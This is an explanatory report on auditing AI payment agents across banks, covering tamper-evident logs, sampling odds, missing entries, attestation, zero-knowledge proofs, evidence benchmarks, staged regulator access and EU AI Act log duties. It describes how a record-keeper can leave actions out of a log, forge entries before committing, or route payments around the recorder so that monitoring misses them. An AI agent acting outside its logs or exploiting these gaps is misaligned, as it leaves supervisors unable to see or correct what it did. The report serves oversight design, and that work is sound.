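A bank can commit to a full record while showing the supervisor only part of it. In the system of field tiers that Oswal describes, software first puts the full record into a standard form with a fixed field order, so that different programs obtain the same fingerprint. It then computes the fingerprint before reducing the fields for disclosure. For the shop's payment, the supervisor would receive the amount, "known payee: no" and a fingerprint that also covers the supplier's name and the payment reference.

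The software fingerprints the full record, so the banks can change what they disclose and the old entries stay valid. If it fingerprinted the reduced version instead, every change to the tiers would change what a fingerprint covered, and an auditor would need to know which tiers applied on the day of each entry.

The bank can also reveal a single field later, because the node computes a separate fingerprint for each field, with its own random number, and joins the fingerprints in a small tree for the record. To disclose the payee while keeping the payment reference hidden, the bank supplies the payee's name, its random number and a few neighbouring fingerprints.

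However, the fingerprint does not show that the reduced fields came from the same record. A node could report "known payee: yes" and attach the fingerprint of a record with a new payee. Oswal's system makes the sender identify the tier table it applied with another fingerprint, which exposes an outdated table but not a lie about the data. Oswal argues that a company has little reason to forge evidence about its own agents and can check the fingerprints itself. This argument is fair when the company is the customer who wants the evidence, but weak when a bank is hiding a breach from its supervisor. The supervisor has to inspect some full records to discover such a lie.

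### How many records to inspect

The supervisor picks record numbers at random after receiving the root, and the bank must produce each record with its proof. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of false records | False records in a million | Records to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
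| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the log, so 299 records are enough whether it has 40,000 entries or a million. The supervisor would see 0.03% of the larger log, and the proofs would take up about 190 kilobytes. Random inspection is therefore compatible with data minimisation when false records are fairly common. It is impractical for detecting a single forged approval, because a 95% chance of finding one false record in a million requires inspecting 950,000 records.

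The supervisor can improve its odds of finding falsified records by inspecting a larger share of the riskiest ones. Suppose the million records include 2,000 payments above €50,000, and the bank has falsified 20 of these. A random sample of 299 records from the whole log would find at least one of the 20 about 0.6% of the time, while a random sample of 299 from the large payments alone would find one at least 95% of the time.

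The calculation assumes that the bank cannot predict the selection. It also assumes that a record the bank cannot produce counts as false, since the bank could otherwise claim to have lost the damaging ones. Finally, it assumes that the inspector can recognise a false record. The proof reveals changes made after the bank sent the root, but an approval forged before then will match the root. To detect the forgery, the inspector needs evidence from outside the log, such as the shop owner's own record of what they approved.

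### Actions that nobody recorded

Inspectors can sample only records that exist. If the node never wrote an entry for a payment, the payment is not in the tree, and every proof the supervisor requests will still succeed.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that better cryptography on the bank's own entries cannot show whether any are missing. If one agent broke a rule once and another never did, the record-keeper can leave out the forbidden action so that both agents have identical signed entries and the same root, and no test of these can tell the agents apart. One authentic entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but proving that it broke none requires independent records that would have shown any breach.

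The paper cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that the agent's harness kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The experiment is small and comes from another preprint, but the proof would predict the internal chain's failure to flag omissions.

Developers of tamper-evident logs often accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agent logs on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

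Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) observes that research has concentrated on making logs immutable, and asks whether a log also stays complete under heavy use. Oswal and Cadeddu describe how their own verification program checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also found that exported records can pass every check even when they are only part of the log. Each export should therefore state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software cannot determine this, it should mark the export as incomplete. Their software did not do so at first.

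**Sole control of credentials.** If only one component can carry out payments, it can be made to record each one first. Rhodes and Kang (2026) prove in *Proof of Execution* that every lasting change has a log entry under four conditions: only the component they call the effector can make such changes, no other credentials work, the effector waits for a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts, and nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key. If the node crashes between recording a payment and sending it, the log contains an entry for a payment that never happened, which is easier to discover than a payment with no entry.

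The proof would fail if a maintenance script held a second copy of the bank's key, or if a bank that ran both components switched the recorder off. The supervisor can rely less on the bank by having someone else run the recorder. This outside recorder needs only each payment's fingerprint, and it adds a number and a signature to make a receipt. The payment network then accepts an agent's order only with that receipt. The raw log stays at the bank, but the banks depend on one more service that can fail.

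**Sequence numbers** that the node assigns can reveal a deleted entry, but not an entry the node never wrote. They are more useful if another party assigns them. For example, if the payment network has numbered the agents' orders from 1 to 40,000 and the node has no entry for 27,316, the supervisor knows which payment to ask about.

**Matching against other parties' records.** Most actions that affect the outside world leave a record somewhere else:

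| Action | Independent record | What the match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a payment | The payment network's list of orders | Whether the shop owner approved it |
| Opening an email | The mail service's access log | What the agent did with the contents |
| Asking for approval | The request and reply on the shop owner's phone | Whether the owner read the request |
| Opening a customer file at the bank | None outside the bank | Whether it happened at all |

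The supervisor can compare the lists without reading them. The bank and the payment network each compute a fingerprint of the order number, amount and payee, using a secret key that the supervisor does not have. A fingerprint that appears on only one list shows that a record is missing or different.

The payment network also handles orders that people send themselves, so it needs a separate key for agents to tell the two apart. A bank could still send an agent's payment under the ordinary key and leave it out of the agent log. The payment would appear in the network's list, but nothing would show that an agent had made it. Matching also fails if the bank and the other party agree to hide the same payment, and it cannot check actions that stay inside the bank.

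### Clocks that disagree

Each node stamps its records with its own clock, so even a small clock error can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the supervisor withdraws an agent's authority at 12:00:00, and the node's log shows a payment at 11:59:58. If the node's clock is five seconds slow, the payment went out at 12:00:03, after the withdrawal. Clock differences can also cause false alarms when records are matched. A payment just before midnight on the network's clock may fall on the next day in the bank's log, so the daily totals differ although nothing is missing. Matching by order number instead of by daily total avoids this.

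Rhodes and Kang have the recorder assign the official time and a running number to each event, and treat all other timestamps as advisory. The recorder's clock must never go backwards. This establishes the order of events within one log, but not across 25 nodes, because each node would have its own clock and a clock that is always five seconds slow still meets the requirement.

The banks can synchronise their clocks with a common source and record the remaining error. Commitments can also limit when a record could have been created, without relying on a bank's clock. If a root reached the supervisor at 11:59:59, every record under it existed by then. If the supervisor publishes a new random number every minute and the node includes the latest one in each record, a record with the 12:00 number cannot have existed before 12:00. With hourly roots, the bank could not prove that the disputed payment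 came before the withdrawal. It would have to send roots more often or rely on the payment network's clock.

### What attestation and zero-knowledge proofs add

The supervisor also needs to know whether a node is running the approved program or a modified one that skips the new-payee rule. An enclave can provide evidence of this through hardware attestation, a signed statement about its program. The supervisor could refuse to renew a node's lease unless the statement matched the approved version.

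Attestation identifies the program but does not prove that it behaves correctly or that its inputs are accurate. Rhodes and Kang note that an attested program can still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions. The approved version might contain a mistake, or the bank might give it a false payment history so that a new payee looks familiar. A payment could also be sent by another route and never reach the program.

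Part of the burden is organisational. Oswal and Cadeddu use a related method in which the computing platform checks properties of the running software and then issues it a credential that expires within minutes. Each agent needs an additional program running beside it, shared storage, a registration entry and a change to how the company deploys it. Oswal and Cadeddu call these requirements the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. *Right to History* cites an earlier design that put an append-only log inside a trusted component and added about 4% performance overhead. That design was for computers that had to agree on shared data, so the overhead may be different for agents.

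A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. The bank could use one to prove that the record behind a given fingerprint satisfies the new-payee rule, which requires that the amount is at most €2,000, the payee is known, or the owner approved. The supervisor would learn that the rule held, but not which of the three conditions was met. Such a proof could also show that the reduced fields in a summary came from the committed record.

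Oswal regards this as the right way to close that gap but has not built it. The proofs require rules written as arithmetic, and operations on text, such as extracting the domain from an email address, take a lot of computation in that form. The agent would also have to wait for the proof. The banks could avoid the wait by proving a whole day's payments overnight, but the supervisor would then learn of a breach only after the money had gone. Rhodes and Kang also leave a zero-knowledge version of their system to future work, so neither project has measured how much computation or time a proof would take per action.

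A zero-knowledge proof covers only the data that the bank committed to. If the bank proves that all 40,000 recorded payments followed the rules, the proof does not reveal a 40,001st payment that the bank never recorded. A payment based on a forged invoice can also satisfy every rule.

### Tests of evidence systems in 2026

Several developers have combined these methods into systems that produce evidence for each agent action. Rhodes and Kang's system issues a signed certificate if an agent's run passes these checks:

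- The run began with a valid authorisation that nobody had withdrawn.
- Each action with an effect refers to a signed permission that covers it.
- No recorded effect follows a refusal.
- The signed entries are in their original order, with their links intact.
- The stated model version, rules, tools and inputs match their fingerprints.

They also prove a limit on the chance that the system certifies a run that in fact broke one of its guarantees. If the cryptography holds and the gateway and recorder are secure, the limit is

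ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

where ε_tc is the chance that an action is missing from the log, ε_dep the chance that the agent used an input nobody declared, and ε_clock the chance that the recorder's clock went backwards. With invented values of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.01%, the limit would be 0.61%. The formula helps to show where the remaining risk lies, but Rhodes and Kang give no measured values for any real deployment.

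In a test on one computer, a prototype rejected all 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and all 10,000 altered logs, and it did not reject any unaltered logs. The paper states that these results confirm that the mechanism works but do not establish security. The bypass attempts appeared in the log without a valid permission, so the test did not cover actions that were missing from the log.

The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the time for one very short task but 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. A typical run of eight events takes up 1.1 kilobytes, so 30 days of logs at 10,000 runs a day would need about 330 megabytes. But to replay a run, the bank must also keep whatever the agent read, which can multiply the storage by 10 to 100. For the payment agent, that includes the text of invoices and emails, so being able to replay every run conflicts with data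 minimisation.

Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore and measured their own prototype. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, also evaluated his own design. He reports that its tamper-evident log worked as designed in a reference implementation, and he leaves testing the full system to others.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Zexun Wang, 2026) proposes giving every action a certificate in a common format, because different kinds of agent software leave different evidence. The same payment may appear as a typed command in one system and as a call to an outside service in another. The certificate records who had authority, whether anyone approved the action and whether the approval step could have stopped it. Some systems only import records after an action is over, and their certificates must record this. Blocked and abandoned actions also receive certificates.

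The test replayed 24 scenarios on four kinds of agent software, for 96 cases in all. The system chose the expected response, such as allowing, blocking or asking for approval, in every case, compared with 58% for fixed rules. When Wang removed the cryptographic part, the system made the same choices, but the fingerprints of the evidence no longer matched and the share of cases with complete proof fell to 71%. A system can therefore make good decisions without keeping sound evidence for them.

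The system rated every case as ready for replay, although only 52% of the expected receipts from the agent software were present. Wang attributes the gap to software in the test that can only be observed from outside. A bank could therefore offer a well-formed certificate for every action even if about half of the underlying receipts were missing. Wang works for Ond Holdings, whose product OSuite uses the design. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Wang withholds the scenarios and the exact thresholds.

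Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, asks when records are good enough to answer questions about a decision, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which rule. The benchmark contains 64 synthetic cases. They cover eight kinds of record, each in a complete version and in seven damaged ones, so the evidence is sufficient in only eight cases. Solozobov compared several ways of judging them:

| Test for sufficient evidence | Cases judged sufficient | Wrongly judged sufficient |
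|---|---|---|
| A trace of the action exists | 56 | 48 |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four familiar types of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a validator for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer checks each question | 8 | 0 |

Accepting any trace as sufficient was wrong in 75% of cases, and accepting any ledger entry was wrong in 50%. The tests that looked only for a trace, a valid format or a ledger entry all failed whenever the record of who had delegated authority was missing. A signed entry for the shop's payment may prove that €3,400 went out without showing who approved it.

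Solozobov's scorer did no better on whole cases than the checklist of documents. It answered 56% of individual questions correctly, but only 25% of those about what the agent had asked to do, been allowed to do and done. The checklist's perfect result may also come from the test's design, since every kind of damage happened to make it fail. Fixed rules generated both the cases and the correct answers, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often real logs have these gaps.

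Solozobov, an independent researcher, has published the data and code, so others can check the results. Until someone repeats the comparison on real logs, the supervisor's safest course is to list what every payment record must show and test each bank's records against that list. The list should be ready before the banks choose a format.

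## How regulators obtain records that stay with local nodes

Under federated oversight, a supervisor that suspects a breach has to obtain records from the banks. It can request them in stages, so that detailed data leave a bank only after less detailed data have shown a need for them. Demanding every raw log at once would create the central store that the architecture was meant to avoid. The following inquiry is invented, including its figures and its rules on who must approve each step.

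| Step | Who authorises it | Personal data that move |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The shared rules, in advance | One coded account number |
| Order to preserve records | The supervisor's head of investigations | None, but banks keep some data for longer |
| Finding the right nodes | The head of investigations | Agent identifiers and amounts, from the payment network |
| Query run at the nodes | An official who is not on the case | Totals |
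| Release of coded records | The same official | Nine payments, with codes in place of names |
| Release of named records | A judge | The full records of three payments |
| Inspection on site | The supervisor's board, and a court if the law requires it | Copies of whatever the inspectors need |

### An alert and an order to preserve records

The inquiry begins with the service that counts how many banks report the same new payee. On a Thursday, the service reports that agents at 14 of the 25 banks have paid an account that nobody had paid before Monday. The supervisor receives a code for the account and the number of banks, but does not yet know who owns the account, who paid into it or which banks are involved.

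The banks delete invoices after 90 days, and a bank with something to hide might delete them sooner. The supervisor therefore orders all 25 banks to preserve the records of every task in which an agent paid this account. If 52 payments match and each task produced 30 records, the order covers 1,560 records. An order to preserve everything from the past 90 days would cover

25 × 40,000 × 90 = 90 million records

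If the forger also used a second account, the banks will go on deleting the records of payments to it under the narrow order. Even so, a narrow order that the supervisor can extend is easier to justify than a blanket one, because a preservation order makes the banks keep customers' data for longer than they had promised, as the court order on ChatGPT's logs made OpenAI do. The narrow order should also expire after a fixed time, such as 60 days, unless the supervisor renews it.

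The banks must preserve the agent as well as its log. If a bank later changes the model, instructions or tools, nobody can rerun the payment under the same conditions. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for serious incidents, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must investigate without delay. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

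### Finding the right nodes

The banks' replies would show which of them hold matching records, but a bank that wanted to avoid the inquiry could falsely reply that it has none. If every agent's payment order carries an identifier, the supervisor can check the replies against the payment network's own records. The supervisor asks the network for the identifiers and amounts on all orders to the suspicious account, without the payers' names. The network's reply lists 52 orders from 14 banks, all above €2,000.

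A regulator can use the identifier to find a record only if it refers to one deployed agent. Chan and colleagues note that this may require cryptographic methods to establish where the agent came from. Without them, a dishonest operator could attach another bank's identifier to its own agent's orders.

The identifier leads to the agent card, which can also state the agent's permissions and goals, the sector it works in, and whether a user or another agent launched it. A card may identify the user, so the supervisor should be able to read single entries on it. At this stage the supervisor needs to know only who deployed the agent and who holds the detailed records. The cards show that nine of the banks run the agent in their own systems, while five buy it as a finished product from the same software vendor. The vendor holds the raw logs for those five, so the supervisor has to send queries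 about them to the vendor.

The trail of records may break if the payment agent passed the job to a second agent. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when one agent has created another. The second agent's card, if it has one, would have to name the first. The banks may also need to combine several agents' logs when one agent continues another's work.

The supervisor also needs a way to find the cards. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes an index for AI agents called NANDA. It would work somewhat like the internet's domain name system, which translates website names into computer addresses. Each entry takes up at most 120 bytes and contains little more than the agent's identifier and the address of a signed description stored elsewhere. An organisation can list every agent separately, or list only its own registry, where others can look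 up its agents. If each of the 25 banks ran 10,000 agents and listed them all, the index would occupy at most 30 megabytes. The supervisor could use it to find out where to ask for records without collecting anything about what the agents had done.

If a supervisor looked up an agent in a bank's own registry, the bank would see that the supervisor was interested in it. The proposal therefore gives each agent's description a second address, which can be on another organisation's server, so that the bank does not see who looked. Raskar and colleagues expect this private route to add 30 to 60 milliseconds, a delay that would not matter in an inquiry. But they rate this part of the design as only partly complete, and their figures for speed and scale are goals.

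The index is also better suited to connecting agents than to investigating them. Agents use it to find where another agent is now, but the supervisor needs to know which version of the payment agent was running on Tuesday, so the banks would have to keep old agent cards for as long as they keep the logs. Raskar and colleagues accept that the index will have poorer information about agents that a company controls tightly, which would probably include a bank's payment agents.

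### A query run at the nodes

The supervisor now sends the same short query to the nine banks and the vendor:

```
for each payment above €2,000 to account CODE since Monday:
    count the payment
    count it as "held" if the node held it for approval
    count it as "approved" if the owner approved before it was sent
return the three totals
```

Each node runs the query on its own raw log and returns only the totals:

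| Where the agent runs | Payments | Held | Approved before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine banks' own systems | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The vendor's system, for five banks | 22 | 13 | 13 |

The totals add up to 52, which matches the payment network's list, so no node has left out a payment. At the nine banks, the new-payee rule worked, but the forged invoices also deceived the shop owners. The supervisor can respond by warning customers, without needing any names. In the vendor's system, nine payments went out without approval, which is a control failure that the supervisor has to investigate.

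The supervisor combines the nine banks' answers because a small count might identify a shop. The official who approves a query should also see earlier queries, since subtracting one total from another can also identify a shop.

A bank that reads a supervisor's query before running it can object if the query is too broad, but it also learns what the supervisor suspects. The supervisor can hide its interest by running a set of standard queries every week and adding the suspicious account to a list of ordinary ones. Standard queries are also easier to check, because the official checking them does not have to assess new code under time pressure.

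The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the safety of medical products through Sentinel, which works similarly. Health insurers and other data partners keep patients' records in a common format, run the agency's queries on their own computers and return the results, mostly as totals. Regulators using such a system can get answers only about facts that the partners have recorded in the common format. If the banks' shared format had no field for the time of approval, the query above would fail at every node.

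### From totals to named records

The two limits on access that Chan and colleagues propose are granularity (the amount of detail) and quantity (the number of records). Each has three levels, which combine into nine forms of access:

| | All records | Approved queries | Particular records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated | Daily totals from every bank | The number of payments to one account | One shop's monthly total |
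| De-identified | Every payment, with codes for names | Coded records of the nine unapproved payments | The coded record of one payment |
| Identifiable | The complete raw logs | The names of everyone who paid the forger | The full record of the shop's €3,400 payment |

Chan and colleagues recommend the lowest granularity and quantity that serve a legitimate purpose. But the nine forms in the table have no single order from harmless to intrusive. A year of coded payments from all 25 banks would reveal far more about the country's businesses than one shop's named record. A single shop's monthly total is formally an aggregate, but it still describes one business. The supervisor therefore has to consider both granularity and quantity at every step, and cannot treat removing names as sufficient.

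In the inquiry, the supervisor next asks for de-identified records of the nine unapproved payments. Each record contains the time, amount, rule version, decision and the facts behind the decision, but no names or invoice text. Six of the payments were checked against an old version of the rules with a €5,000 threshold, because the vendor had failed to install the new one. The supervisor can order the vendor to correct this without knowing which shops were affected, and the vendor can contact those shops itself.

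The other three payments passed under the current rules because the forger was listed in the log as a known payee. To find out why the forger was listed, the supervisor needs to compare the shops' payment histories with the owners' own records, which it cannot do without names. It therefore asks a judge, acting as the independent adjudicator, for the names. The judge allows it to obtain the full records of the three payments and each shop's earlier payments to the same account, but not the rest of the mailbox.

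One of the three is the shop's €3,400 payment. Its history contains a €50 payment to the same account in January, but the payment network never received such an order. The entry is also missing from the records the vendor committed to in January, so someone must have added it later. By now, the supervisor has learned the names of three of the shops behind the 52 payments. Further queries would not help much, because the supervisor can no longer assume the vendor's answers are honest.

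### Inspection on site

Inspectors can examine what a query does not reach, such as backups, the list of people who opened the log, and stray copies of the key to the payment network. They can also question the technicians separately. While searching, they may see the records of customers unrelated to the case, but they need to take away only the relevant records.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, shows what such an inspection can involve. Its inspection powers belong to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and cover only certain systems, so the banks' supervisor could not rely on them. Under these powers, officials may enter business premises, examine data on any medium, take copies, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. The AI Office can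 also order a company to retain data, explain its system or give access to it.

If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask for the grounds for suspicion but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's case file. This check is weaker than the one Chan and colleagues envisage, in which an adjudicator would decide whether the need was compelling. However, the Omnibus limits later use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act. Under such a rule, inspectors who found a record of a shop's unpaid taxes could not use it in a tax case.

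The AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors. An outside evaluator could work permanently inside an organisation, with access to the raw log but no right to take records out. The evaluator might send the supervisor only findings, record numbers and fingerprints. They would see ordinary days as well as days the organisation had prepared for, and could check a suspicion within hours.

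Permanent inspection needs far more people than periodic visits. If one inspector spent a week at each of the 25 banks twice a year, the visits would take 50 weeks, roughly one full-time job. Stationing an evaluator at every bank would take 25 full-time evaluators. Each would also be another insider who could misuse the records, and would see only one bank's part of a campaign spread across many.

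Evaluators may also be reluctant to criticise an organisation that pays them and can replace them. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office chooses its own experts and may recover its supervision and enforcement costs from operators that do not comply. To separate payment from selection in a similar way, the supervisor could hire the evaluators with money from a fund that all the banks pay into, whether or not any of them has broken a rule.

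### When a node reports nothing wrong

A procedure for obtaining records only helps a supervisor who knows there is something to look for. This inquiry began because the nodes reported a new payee and a central service counted the reports. If the forger had used a different account at every bank, the service would have found nothing. Each node would have recorded properly approved payments, and no bank would have had a reason to raise an alarm.

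Random inspection does not depend on an alarm, but its chance of finding fraud depends on which records the inspector samples. In the forged-invoice campaign, each bank's agents make ten fraudulent payments a day among 40,000 actions. A random sample of 299 records from one bank's day would include a fraudulent payment only about 7% of the time. If the inspector sampled 30 at random from that day's 110 payments above €2,000 to new payees, the chance of including one would be 96%. Because the entries look normal, the inspector would also have to call the suppliers named on the invoices. The supervisor could not make 30 calls for every bank each day, 750 in all, but it could choose one bank at random each day and make 30.

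Complaints come from people with information that the local node lacks. The real packaging supplier can tell that its invoice is unpaid, although it may take several weeks to notice. If it complained 45 days after the forged payment, half of the 90-day period for keeping the invoice would already have passed. A supervisor that received complaints through the banks would also depend on each bank to pass them on, so suppliers and shop owners need a way to complain directly to the supervisor. The AI Act provides for complaints to authorities and allows the AI Office to use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

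An employee who knows that a node has been skipping a rule, or that a colleague has altered entries, can report it by giving the supervisor a list of record numbers, without copying customers' records. The supervisor can mix those numbers into a larger random request so that the bank does not learn of the report. The proof that comes with each record would show whether the bank changed it after committing to it. The bank must also be unable to tell which employee looked up the numbers. The access log that deters snooping would record this, so an independent person, rather than the bank's managers, should review it.

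These methods work best for harm that somebody outside the bank can notice. If an agent reads customer files it should have left alone and does nothing with them, no supplier goes unpaid and no customer complains. Only a random inspection or an employee is likely to reveal the access.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The shared rules in the banking example determine what the supervisor may ask for. Real supervisors in the EU also have to consider the AI Act, but most of its record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples of high-risk agents, including those that score credit applications, filter job applicants, decide on healthcare benefits or price insurance. Its examples don't include agents that pay suppliers. If the payment agent isn't high-risk, the supervisor's access to its log must be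 based on financial services law and whatever rules the banks have agreed to.

An agent that assesses loan applications for the same banks would be covered. These are the main provisions on its records:

| Provision | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
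| Article 21 | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and cooperate with authorities | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the first four duties and came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Except for systems meant for public authorities, a system already on the market when the duties start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced its loan agent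 in 2027 and left the design alone could stay outside these duties, although developers rarely leave agents unchanged for long.

The AI Act Documents website's page on *Article 73* gives the earlier date for incident reports. But the Omnibus postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much effect the duty to report incidents with such systems can have before December 2027.

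### What the logs contain and how long they last

*Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. For most systems, no specific fields are compulsory, but a narrower rule for remote biometric identification requires some, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. Two banks could therefore both comply for the loan agent while keeping logs that the supervisor cannot compare.

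Before the Omnibus passed, Help Net Security reported that two technical standards on logging were still drafts. The article's writer, who is developing a product that signs agents' logs, argues that a log someone could alter undetected has no value as evidence. This goes too far, since a matching record from the payment network can support an unsigned log. Without such a record, however, a bank would find it hard to rebut a customer who denied approving a payment.

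The six-month minimum for keeping logs in the European Commission's *Article 26* applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions instead keep the logs as part of the documents that financial services law requires. A banking rule written without agents in mind may therefore determine how long the loan agent's log is kept.

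The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be short for an investigation, since the AI Office has five years from an infringement to use its enforcement powers. Suppose a company outside the financial sector uses an agent that unfairly rejects job applicants in January, and deletes the logs in July, as the minimum allows. If a pattern of unfair rejections emerges in October, the AI Office may still have more than four years to act but no logs to examine.

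### Access to logs and reports of incidents

Under the AI Act, a bank's existing financial supervisor normally oversees the bank's high-risk systems used in direct connection with financial services, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures that the two coordinate. Because the rule is limited to systems directly connected with financial services, a single bank's records could fall under different authorities. The financial supervisor would normally oversee the bank's loan agent, but another authority would probably oversee an agent that screens its job applicants, even if one node kept both logs.

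*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires providers to give regulators access to logs, but only to logs under the providers' control. If a bank runs a purchased loan agent on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to hand over. To get the bank's copy, the supervisor would have to use the bank's duty to cooperate as a deployer and the supervisor's own general powers under EU market surveillance law. A bank that built its own loan agent would be both provider and deployer, so both sets of duties would apply.

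Article 74 also requires providers to give authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where the authorities need this for their tasks. Access is staged, so authorities may obtain the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the other material have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This material can help authorities explain why a loan agent tends to reject certain applicants, but they need the log to find out what it did with a particular application.

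The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities without waiting for a request. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for widespread infringements and some other grave incidents. A first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

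A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider first and then the authorities. This order can help reveal patterns across banks, because a provider that hears from three of them may recognise a common cause before any single bank could. But no deadline starts until somebody identifies an incident, so a bank that suspects one may be tempted to delay the investigation that would confirm it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates from 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for guidance.

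A supervisor may share the records it obtains with other bodies. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain information and documentation through the authority when they need it for their work, and the Omnibus lets the authority request it from the provider or deployer on their behalf. National authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's common supervisory system should also send the European Central Bank any information that may interest it. The authorities have a duty of confidentiality, but each transfer creates another copy. A supervisor that requests only coded records limits what other bodies can obtain from it.

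### Two authorities for one agent

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems in which the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. It excludes systems that financial institutions themselves provide if those systems fall under the financial supervisor. When a bank buys such a product from a model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the Office's sole responsibility does not extend to the bank as deployer. If the developer held the detailed logs, the financial supervisor would have to ask the AI Office to act.

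The supervisor's request to the AI Office must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If the supervisor sent its request two months after the incident, the answer might arrive as the six-month minimum for keeping logs ran out. Invoices that the bank deletes after 90 days would already be gone. The supervisor therefore needs to secure the bank's records before it writes to the Office, and should ask the Office to immediately order the developer to keep its logs.

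The AI Office can request information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may refuse a simple request, but can be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A formal decision makes the answer compulsory, and the AI Office can impose penalty payments until the company complies. Both must state the legal basis, the purpose and exactly what information is sought, which leaves less room for a general search through a company's logs.

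The Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models, which it has had since August 2026, apply to the companies that provide the models. Help Net Security explains that building a loan agent on a model does not make the model itself high-risk, and that the duties for high-risk systems apply to the finished agent. An inquiry into how a developer trained or tested its model would not give a bank supervisor the log of one bank's loan decisions.

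### Records held abroad

The software vendor in the inquiry might store its logs outside the EU, but the AI Office's officials may enter premises only within the Union. They may examine relevant data in any medium, but the Omnibus does not mention foreign servers that the vendor's staff can access from an office in the EU. The vendor could also claim that foreign law forbids disclosure. Penalty payments would put pressure on the vendor, but they could not prevent the records from being deleted during the dispute.

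Within the EU, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states, with support from the AI Office. A similar arrangement covers a vendor's servers outside the EU only if the governments involved have agreed on one.

The vendor might avoid part of the problem by running the supervisor's query where the logs are and returning totals, which is less likely to conflict with the other country's law than exporting complete records. But if the totals looked wrong, the supervisor would have no practical way to send inspectors and would have to rely on the payment network's list, the vendor's earlier commitments and the shop owners' records.

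Each bank could instead require its vendor to keep an encrypted copy of the log in the bank's own country, with the bank holding the key. The supervisor could then inspect that copy without the vendor's cooperation. The copy would be another store of sensitive data that someone might break into, but the shared rules could limit it to payments above a certain amount. The supervisor could make keeping the copy a condition of renewing the lease under which the vendor's agents work.
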